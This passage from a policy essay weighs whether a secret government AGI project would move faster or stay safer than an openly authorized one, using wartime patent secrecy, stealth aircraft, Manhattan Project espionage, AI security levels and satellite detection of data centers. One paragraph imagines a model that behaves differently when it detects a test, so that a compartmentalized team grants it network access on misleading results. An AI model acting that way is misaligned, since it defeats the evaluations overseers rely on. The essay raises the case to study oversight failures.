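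Inventions kept secret for longer led to fewer later inventions. Among firms and inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which stayed secret for longer. The difference came from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Gross therefore thinks the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently lose the original ideas.

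Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without a government customer changed the most. Secrecy also delayed commercial use. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

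*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied peacetime secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. It found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had temporarily kept secret. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study counted citations to the older patents that the secret ones built on. It compared 505 of these older patents with 1,244 others of the same field and age that had been cited equally often until then, but whose next improvement was public.

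When a secrecy order lasted at least three years, the older patents received about 41% fewer citations while it was in force. The loss was 45% when citations were counted for five more years, so inventors did not catch up after the order ended. The loss during secrecy was 29% under a different statistical model. Orders of less than a year, which hardly delayed publication, had no detectable effect, so it is less likely that secret patents simply came from fields already in decline. Citations also fell among firms that did no research for the Pentagon, so the result does not just reflect military contractors hiding their work.

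The government still uses this power. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* counts 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, and an order can cover an invention a private company made without public money.

Both studies measure how secrecy affects progress outside the secret program, rather than the program's own speed. Gross found no detectable effect on later citations for the wartime research office's own contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with other military suppliers. A secret AGI project running alongside private companies might likewise maintain its pace while companies and universities lost the chance to build on its work. A centralized project would employ most of the people who could build on its work, so how much secrecy slowed it would depend on how freely its teams could talk to each other.

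### The U-2 and the F-117

The U-2 is the best example in favor of secret development. It first flew in August 1955, about eight months after Eisenhower approved it, and was photographing the Soviet Union by July 1956. According to Richelson (2013), in *The Secret History of the U-2*, the CIA agreed to pay Lockheed $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, and the company built them for $18,977,597, including its profit but not the engines, which the Air Force supplied. The CIA used funds it could spend without ordinary receipts, and before the contract was signed it mailed a check for $1.25 million to the home of Lockheed's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson.

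Much of the speed came from how Johnson organized the work. His engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line and could often fix a design problem in hours. The CIA told Lockheed what the aircraft had to do and left most of the technical details to the company. Secrecy did help with the engines, which the Air Force diverted from its bomber and tanker production because a separate order might have attracted attention. But James Baker, who designed the camera lenses, worked in the open. A CIA officer told him not to classify his documents, reasoning that special security measures would slow him down and draw attention to the work.

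The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew 31 months after Lockheed received the development contract in November 1978 and entered service 60 months after the contract, at $42.6 million per aircraft excluding development. When the Air Force acknowledged the program in 1988, officers presented it as a model of what officials could do without the usual oversight. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53% and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed.

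Secrecy caused some of the delay. Every worker needed a clearance, which took several months, and the workforce grew from about 75 people to a few thousand. Ben Rich, who ran the project at Lockheed, said the clearance problem "held us back". People still waiting for clearance worked in a shop known as "the icebox", on parts that did not reveal what the aircraft was.

Secrecy had also nearly kept Lockheed out of the competition. When the Pentagon's research agency asked companies for ideas for a stealthy fighter in 1974, it did not invite Lockheed, whose earlier work on hiding aircraft from radar was a CIA secret. The company could bid only after the CIA let it describe some of that work.

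The two programs' managers did have unusual freedom. The first F-117 program manager, Alan Brown, dealt with an Air Force monitoring team of only six officers, which he called "delightful". *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (Smith, Shulman and Leonard, 1996) recommends two parts of the F-117's management for use elsewhere: giving the program office more authority, and writing very few performance requirements into the contract. Neither depends on secrecy, but both require the government and the contractor to trust each other. Many of the controls that the F-117 avoided were introduced because that trust was missing.

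The F-16 fighter was developed openly. The Air Force chose it in January 1975, the first development aircraft flew about 23 months later, and the F-16 entered service in late 1980. It reached first flight faster than the F-117 but took somewhat longer to enter service. The comparison is rough, because prototypes had already flown in both cases and the F-117 was the more novel design. The F-117 also used the F-16's flight-control computers and the engines of the Navy's F/A-18, so some of its speed came from work done openly.

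Two successes are also weak evidence about the average secret program. In *Pentagon Budget Goes Black* (2005), the defense analyst Steven Kosiak calls the record of classified weapons programs "mixed". He counts the F-117 and the B-2 bomber as successes and blames weak scrutiny and compartmentalization for problems in other programs, including the cancelled A-12.

### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

Groves divided the Manhattan Project into strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to make an exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Scientists there could discuss problems across divisions, and many attended a weekly meeting on the laboratory's work as a whole. Groves still restricted their contact with other sites. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely over security rules. The exception also gave the Soviet spy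 Klaus Fuchs a wider view of the design than strict compartments would have allowed.

The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed calculations at Los Alamos. Young soldiers there ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and by his account they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they finished nine in the next three months, working nights and inventing better methods. The explanation can't account for all of this ninefold increase in speed, since the group also had a new leader and had learned to run several problems at once. Feynman was also recalling these events three decades later.

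The other case was at Oak Ridge, where thousands of people separated the uranium needed for a bomb. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and saw workers moving containers of uranium dissolved in water. The plant's managers knew roughly how much uranium metal a bomb required and planned never to keep that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though there would not have been an atomic explosion. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to warn them. Feynman told the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's engineers learned how neutrons behave. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

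Some of the work at Oak Ridge did not suffer from compartmentalization. Many of the operators who adjusted the separation machines were young women straight from high school, who knew only which way to turn a dial when a needle moved. In a contest arranged by the project's managers, they produced more than a team of scientists, who kept stopping to investigate small changes. Compartmentalization therefore does little harm when a task is routine and its hazards are known.

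Much AI development is neither. Suppose one Larkspur team discovers that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, while another team in a separate compartment relies on test results to decide how much network access to give the model. The second team could follow every rule it knew and still make the kind of mistake that Oak Ridge's managers nearly made.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later explained why officials tend to overlook such drawbacks. Its 1997 report described secrecy as a form of government regulation that differs from others because the public can't know how much of it there is or what it covers. The Commission warned that too much secrecy leaves both policymakers and the public poorly informed. Its members ranged from the conservative Republican Jesse Helms to the Democrat Lee Hamilton, according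 to the *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997). They accepted that some secrets need strong protection, and they did not measure how much secrecy slows a program.

### How much time could a national AI project save?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most specific estimate for AI. It estimates how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government combined private computing resources and spent the same share of national income as it did on the Apollo moon program at its peak. That share was 0.8%, which would now be about $244 billion a year. Training runs are measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations they use.

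| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending per year, for three years | $244 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | 80% |
| Speed bought per dollar in the first year | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second |
| Yearly improvement in speed per dollar | 30% |
| Length of the training run | 100 days |
| Share of the chips' capacity in use | 40% |
| Gain from less precise arithmetic | 2 times |

Multiplying these together gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho also used Nvidia's expected sales to estimate that the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. An earlier Epoch study had asked whether companies could reach a similar scale by around 2030, so Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could reach it about two years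 sooner.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government used the Defense Production Act to speed up construction.

The estimate measures the effect of money and pooled resources. It doesn't assume a particular level of secrecy, and keeping the project from the public wouldn't increase any figure in the calculation. Hiding the project might reduce the total, because the government would have to take over most of the country's AI chips and build a huge power supply without explaining why.

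Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the existing computers under one organization would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five. At the usual growth rate of four times a year, that equals about one year of growth. The other year would have to come from devoting more of the chips to a single run and supplying it with enough electricity.

Private spending has since weakened the case for federal money. According to Harris and Harris, the largest cloud companies expected to spend more on infrastructure in 2025 than Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget, and companies spent even more in 2026. Not all of that pays for AI chips in the United States, but a government that added $244 billion a year would still be enlarging an existing boom. Its main advantage over investors would be the power to combine rival companies' chips. The end-of-2027 date has also become less realistic, because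 a project starting in December 2026 could not buy three years' worth of chips by then and would have to take over chips that companies already own.

Berg and Ho list other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and large purchases would raise chip prices. Developers also have to run experiments in sequence before a very large training run, and extra chips wouldn't eliminate that delay.

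More computing power does not guarantee earlier AGI either. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that money speeds up a project only after researchers have divided the problem into parts that many teams can work on at the same time. The United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to build. In the 1980s the Pentagon spent about $100 million a year on an AI program that Levin and Maas consider premature for the same reason. A two-year lead in computing power could be decisive if AGI requires only larger models, but if it needs new ideas, the project would depend more on who could work there and whom they could talk to.

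### Clearances and foreign researchers

A secret project would have to clear its staff, and Anthropic's 18 months of vetting suggest that the government is not much faster at this than it was during the F-117 program. A president could prioritize an AGI project's applicants, but investigators would still have to check people who have lived, studied and worked in several countries.

When computing power grows fourfold a year, even a six-month delay in starting would halve a project's initial computing power relative to its rivals. The project could avoid some of the delay as Lockheed did, by giving people unclassified work until their clearances arrived. Such work would be easy to find for engineers building data centers, but harder to find for the researchers the project most needed.

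Citizenship is a bigger obstacle than waiting time. Under current rules, only US citizens can hold a security clearance, with narrow exceptions that don't extend to top secret material. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad may have since become US citizens, but a project that excluded noncitizens would still lose a substantial part of the country's talent.

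The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and British scientists, including Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos. An AGI project could seek similar exceptions, but would face the same choice between losing able people and admitting a few spies. An openly acknowledged project would also need clearances if it protected its methods as strictly, but it could recruit publicly and give more of its work to researchers without clearances, as the CIA did with Baker's lenses.

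Classification would also cut the project off from outside safety researchers, who Kokotajlo thinks would catch errors that insiders miss. This could speed up the project in the short run, because nobody outside could demand another test. It would slow the project down if a flaw surfaced late and forced the team to retrain a model that had taken months to build. The project could give security clearances to independent reviewers in advance, but it would have to guess which skills it would need.

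### Companies that already work in secret

Defenders of secrecy can reply that much of this openness is already gone. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or how much computing power it had used. Leading companies now routinely withhold their best methods from competitors. If a government took over that work and classified it, scientists might lose access to little that companies don't already keep secret.

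This is a strong objection to applying the patent results directly, since both studies compare secrecy with publication, not with trade secrecy. But commercial secrets leak in ways that help the whole field. Researchers change employers and take ideas with them, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Companies also sell their models, so millions of users find faults that the developers missed. A classified project would lose most of this exchange of ideas and most of the testing by users.

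A project that restricts the flow of ideas could lose much or all of the advantage it gains from pooling chips. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months or so, a team that missed three years of progress would need about 23 times as much computing power as one that had kept up. At fourfold growth a year, Berg and Ho's two-year lead amounts to about 16 times as much computing power. Missing three years of progress is an extreme case, because a centralized project would start with most of the best researchers, who would discover many of the same methods themselves and could still read whatever others published.

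### How well aircraft and patents stand in for AI

Aircraft designers know fairly early whether they have succeeded, because they can test whether the plane flies and avoids radar. AI developers may not know what a model can do until many people have used it, so outside users are more valuable to them than they were to Lockheed. Aircraft programs also needed thousands of workers with security clearances to build each design, while an AI project can copy a finished model almost for free. Its staffing problem therefore mostly concerns a smaller number of researchers, and the government may find it easier to give them special treatment.

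Evidence from patents applies less well to AI methods, which spread mainly through papers, code and conversation. Many of the secret inventions Gross studied were physical products, and follow-on inventions took years to appear. AI researchers can test a new idea within days, so secrecy might slow progress sooner, but other teams might also rediscover a hidden method sooner.

Automation could change secrecy's effect on speed more than any other factor. If AI systems did most of the research, the project would need fewer clearances and would depend less on foreign staff or outside ideas. Secrecy would then slow the work less than it did at Los Alamos or Lockheed. The remaining staff would be more like Oak Ridge's managers, supervising a process whose dangers they might not understand, and there would be fewer visitors like Segrè to notice those dangers.

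## Whether secrecy keeps a rival from catching up

An AGI project's managers could try to hide the project's existence, the methods its researchers use, or the model weights they produce. Hiding each one requires different protections and weakens democratic control to a different degree.

| What officials hide | What it takes | What a rival gains if they fail | What legislators and voters lose |
|---|---|---|---|
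| Weights | Isolated servers that few people can reach | A working system | Very little, since no legislator needs a copy |
| Methods | Compartments, vetting, limits on speech and travel | The means to build similar systems, given enough chips | Outside experts who could check safety claims |
| Existence | Concealed budgets, cover stories, control over public records | A target for its spies | The chance to vote on the project or object to it |

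A rival that steals a model's weights gets one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that stealing a method can be worth more, because a country with enough chips and capable engineers could apply it to successive generations of models.

### What spies told Moscow about the bomb

Soviet intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project's existence and many of its methods. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed communist, began passing British atomic research to Moscow in 1941 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first nuclear test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb.

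Theodore Hall, who arrived at Los Alamos aged 18, approached Soviet contacts on his own in late 1944, so Moscow could compare his account of the bomb's design with Klaus Fuchs's independent one. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of components. George Koval, a trained Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge after the US Army drafted him. All four men were authorized to work at these sites.

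Historians and Soviet scientists mostly think spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb program two years or less. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the program, estimated that the spies saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), and noted that Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. In the 1990s, after former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, Soviet scientists published records showing that the stolen information had steered them away from dead ends but left them many problems to solve.

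The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. If spies saved it between six months and two years, it would otherwise have tested one between early 1950 and the summer of 1951, within the range of 1950 to 1953 that an American intelligence estimate had given in 1946. The test looked like a triumph of espionage because in July 1949 the CIA had called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable.

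A delay of a year or two mattered little in a nuclear rivalry that lasted for decades. A similar delay might matter much more for AGI if the first country to build it gained a permanent advantage. Stolen AI weights would also save a rival more work than Fuchs's papers did, because the rival would not have to build the equivalent of a reactor.

By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb than nearly every member of Congress. Secrecy was more effective against Germany and Japan, whose intelligence services learned very little about the project. The Soviet spies were cleared insiders, so keeping appropriators ignorant did nothing to stop them. Few legislators would have asked for the bomb's design, which was what Soviet scientists wanted. Congress needed to know the project's purpose, cost and risks, and that information would have helped a Soviet engineer much less.

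The known spies may not be all of them. The American public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s or Koval until 2007.

### Keeping the bomb out of the newspapers

Hiding the bomb project's existence took a lot of work beyond guarding its laboratories. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or several related subjects. Army security agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of which involved careless talk rather than spying.

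Some leaks appeared in print. In March 1944, *The Cleveland Press* published a travel piece about a closed town in New Mexico where a "second Einstein" named Oppenheimer was working on something secret. The same month, *Astounding Science Fiction* ran a story about a uranium bomb. Investigators questioned its author and editor, who said they had relied on published physics. The editor argued that readers would notice if his magazine stopped printing stories about atomic power.

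In 1942 the Soviet physicist Flerov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. A rival could detect an AGI project in a similar way if well-known researchers left their companies and stopped publishing. Officials could reduce this risk by leaving most of them in their existing jobs, but then more of the work would stay outside the secure site.

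American editors cooperated because the country was at war. In peacetime, a government would find it much harder to keep a project out of the press without threatening reporters, and those threats would harm voters even if no foreign spy ever looked for the site.

### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model-weight security defined five levels according to the attackers each should probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to training methods in 2026.

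| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires for methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic controls, such as encryption and good passwords |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Formal compartments and screening of new staff |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet; strict travel rules |
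| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work and housing on site |

A project can protect different assets at different levels. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. An AGI project could similarly guard its weights closely while letting outside scientists examine much of its research.

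The highest security level would make legislative oversight harder, because no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Lower levels can help overseers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count whistleblower protection as a security measure from level 2 upward, so a project that punished people for reporting problems would weaken its own security.

Companies do not publish which level they have reached, so outsiders can only estimate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many have probably met the first two levels and could reach the third without drastically changing how they work, but they expect the top levels to require government help. However, the speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, said some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's second level for weights forbids.

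Level 5 is still partly a goal. Researchers published a first version of a detailed standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that preparing the necessary buildings and vetted staff can take years. Harris and Harris agree that "security can't be bolted on later". A government that wanted level 5 for an AGI project would therefore have to start early, and it could ask Congress openly for the money without revealing any training method.

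Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted only 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. The experts' ratings are judgments about what attackers could do, rather than a count of actual thefts.

### Spying on American AI companies

On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal AI technology. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's main civilian intelligence service would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not created a dedicated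 counterintelligence framework like the one it had created for quantum technology.

Other witnesses described the same change that year. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith testified that much sensitive technology had moved from government laboratories and classified programs into private companies. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) called China a "fast-following adversary". A close follower has good reason to steal because it may already have the engineers and some of the chips needed to use what it takes.

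In the clearest known insider case, a federal jury convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking documents about Google's AI chips and data centers. A former CIA officer told senators that Ding used the technology to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. In early 2023, a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public more than a year later.

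Neither case involved a known theft of frontier model weights. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful theft may go unreported, since spies would hide it and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The cases show that people want this technology and sometimes get it, but not how often they succeed.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without entering a laboratory. Defense One reported that the White House and major companies had accused Chinese firms of secretly using American models to improve their own, a practice known as distillation. A project that sold no access to its AI would avoid this risk, and Congress could impose that restriction publicly.

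### What outsiders can see of a large AI project

Larkspur's $60 billion budget gives a sense of how much officials would have to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips and buildings. If Larkspur spent $40 billion of that budget on data centers, it would have slightly more than one gigawatt.

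Analysts can recognize such a site by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of Larkspur's size. An earlier estimate, reported in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), found only about 500 data centers above that size worldwide. A foreign intelligence service could examine many of them individually.

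Analysts also have time to look for large data centers while they are being built. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and cleared ground is visible even in free satellite images. In the United States, analysts can also read air pollution, water and building permits, many of which are online.

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a research group that mostly uses public information. However, most companies in the database announced their data centers or made little effort to conceal them, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI also prioritizes the largest sites, so a site may be missing only because it is small.

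Outsiders can learn much less about what happens inside a data center than about its exterior. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that ordinary satellite photographs can't show the chips. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company is using a site, and some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

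A secret project's workers and purchases can reveal information that photographs don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to records from suppliers of specialized equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that even a compartmentalized state project needs many workers, any of whom might disclose it. Chip records are useful but incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures showing that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.

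An AGI project would probably be easier to hide in China than in the United States, where foreign analysts can use local records, commercial photographs and news reports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls even China's total computing power an unanswered question, though intelligence agencies may know more than the public. Harris and Harris's prediction that China would quickly notice an American project is therefore more convincing than a claim that any country would notice any project.

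### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A* examines the opposite case, in which China hides a project from the United States. It assumes that the two countries have agreed to inspect each other's AI work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

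A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that China, if it prepared for a year and acted competently, could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The range is an 80% confidence interval, and the median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. The project's staff had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

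That median suggests that a large project could be hidden. At the H100's power consumption, 1.5 million chips would need about two gigawatts, more than Larkspur has, although newer chips can do the same work with less electricity. But the estimate uses a demanding standard of proof, suited to a government accusing a treaty partner of cheating. A rival deciding whether to speed up its own program may act on suspicion.

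The hidden computing power is also only one-eighteenth that of the project Berg and Ho imagined, which would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win.

The scenario applies only partly to an American project. Without an agreement, China would have no inspectors in the United States, so the project would be easier to hide. But the AI Futures Project assumes that most training outside the hidden project is limited. An American project with no such agreement would have to outpace competitors who could use all their chips.

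### If AGI needed much less computing power

Better methods could eventually make an AGI project much easier to hide. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, training that takes one gigawatt today would need only 10 megawatts in just under four and a half years. Ten megawatts is the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. More efficient chips would shorten that time.

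Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power required for AI shrinks, the first part of enforcing an agreement on it that will fail is finding hidden computers. Inspectors could still watch known sites and track new chips, but they would have too many ordinary buildings to search for older chips. Splitting a project among smaller sites could create the same problem sooner, though coordinating the sites would take more effort and create more connections to protect.

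This is a good reason to doubt that satellites will always reveal an AGI project, but a weaker reason to expect a small hidden project to stay ahead. Rivals with larger data centers could use the better methods too, unless only the hidden project knew them. Its lead would then depend mainly on keeping those methods secret, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider much harder than protecting model weights.

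A government might hide a team of fifty people who had discovered such a method and could test it in an existing data center, without a new power station or an unusual budget request. The government might have a real lead to protect, and hiding the team's existence could delay a rival's spies. But legislators would be least likely to discover this kind of project for themselves, so deep secrecy would reduce democratic control the most in the case where the security argument for it is best.

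### What hiding the project would add

An openly authorized Larkspur could meet every level 5 requirement, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not test whether concealment would add protection.

A calculation with invented odds shows how much the extra protection could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose that once a foreign service knows about Larkspur, it has a 5% chance each year of stealing something important. Over five years, the chance of at least one such theft from the open version is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the deep version stays hidden for the first two years, it is at risk for only three, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

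If better security halved the yearly risk instead, the open version's total risk would be about 12%, slightly lower than with two years of hiding. Doing both would lower it to about 7%. Defenders of deep secrecy can therefore fairly say that concealment adds something even to excellent security, but the gain depends on the rival staying unaware for much of the project.

The project would have few valuable weights to steal in its first two years, when it was still clearing land and installing chips. By the time it had trained a powerful model, its electricity demand and staff could have been attracting attention for years. Hiding the project would therefore protect the weights least, though it might protect methods that researchers discovered early.

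Announcing a goal also reveals less now than it would have in 1942, when learning that the Allies were trying to build an atomic bomb was valuable intelligence. China already knows that American companies are trying to build AGI, so news that a particular approach has worked would be more useful to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and copy. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive one about four months later.

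Congress could therefore publish Larkspur's goal, cost and stopping conditions while delaying news of its technical successes. Legislators would still need a confidential way to learn about those successes, especially if the AI had become capable enough to meet a stopping condition.

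## Openly authorized megaprojects as an alternative

In the open version of Larkspur, the public knows the project's goal, its price and the conditions for stopping it, but the weights and methods stay classified. No government has tried to build AGI that way, but legislatures have openly funded other very large technical projects. The Apollo program, the European physics laboratory CERN and the Human Genome Project all reached their goals. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, after spending about $2 billion on it.

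### Apollo

In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked for a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* On May 25 he went before Congress and proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. He said this would cost an extra $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7–9 billion more over the next five. He also said it would be better not to go at all than to go only halfway.

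Congress agreed, but NASA still had to ask for money every year. James Webb, NASA's administrator, tried without much success to commit Congress and future presidents to long-term funding, according to the NASA history *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The yearly votes gave an honest manager a reason to pad his budget. Webb padded the first estimate of about $20 billion as much as he could, so that NASA could still reach the Moon if Congress gave it less than it requested.

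*Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, records that appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965 and that Congress cut $517 million from the $5.1 billion request for fiscal 1968. The cuts hit programs planned for after Apollo hardest. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA as a whole received about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, when Apollo spending peaked. Apollo cost $25.8 billion and first landed a crew on the Moon a little over eight years after Kennedy's speech.

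Although Apollo was a public program, NASA was not candid about its problems. On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts. At a Senate hearing the next month, Walter Mondale asked about a report of serious problems at North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. NASA's witnesses said they knew of no such report. But Samuel Phillips, the general who managed Apollo, had sent the company a harsh review in December 1965, and NASA had not told Congress. Managers on the A-12 had hidden bad news in much the same way, but Mondale could pursue the Apollo matter in public, and his colleagues could read about it in the newspapers. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew a crew 21 months after the fire.

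Apollo also ran alongside a secret space program and used some of its technology. The National Reconnaissance Office launched spy satellites throughout the 1960s, and Kodak had first developed the camera system in NASA's Lunar Orbiter probes, which photographed possible landing sites, for one of those satellites. NASA published the pictures while the government kept the camera's origin secret. An open Larkspur would have to protect its training methods in roughly the same way.

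### CERN and the Human Genome Project

The CERN convention, a public treaty that twelve European governments signed in 1953, forbids "work for military requirements" and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council, cast by its government's delegates. National parliaments therefore control CERN only indirectly, through ratification and funding.

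CERN's council approved the laboratory's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in December 1994. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than its budget of 2.6 billion, and its planned completion slipped from 2005 to 2007. The collider started in September 2008 and broke down nine days later, but by 2012 physicists had used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. Fourteen years from approval to startup would be a very long time in AI, but CERN could wait because nobody expected a rival to gain power over Europe by finding the particle first.

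The Human Genome Project faced a rival. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy began the project in 1990, with a public plan to spend about $3 billion over 15 years reading the full sequence of human DNA. They reserved at least 3% of the budget for studying its ethical, legal and social effects, which none of the secret weapons programs did. In 1996 the main laboratories agreed to put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours.

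Two years later the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would finish the sequence in three years for perhaps a tenth of the price. Celera could download everything the public project produced while selling access to its own data. The public laboratories kept releasing their data, moved up their deadline for a rough draft, and announced the draft jointly with Celera in June 2000. They declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

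Open data helped a competitor, but it also gave others more to build on. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera had sequenced first, and sold on its own terms, led to about 20–30% less later research and product development, which is consistent with the evidence from secret patents.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

President Reagan approved the Super Collider in January 1987. Its ring would have been 87 kilometers around, more than three times the length of CERN's, and the Energy Department expected the project to cost $4.4 billion. The estimate passed $8 billion in 1991 and reached roughly $11 billion in 1993.

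Members of Congress could follow every increase in the cost of the Superconducting Super Collider, because auditors reported on it publicly, and they could also see who would benefit. Twenty-five states had proposed sites, and many of their representatives supported the collider while they still hoped to win it. Much of that support disappeared when the Energy Department chose Texas in November 1988. The House voted to stop the project in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 against another attempt to save it, and the project ended with about 23 kilometers of tunnel dug.

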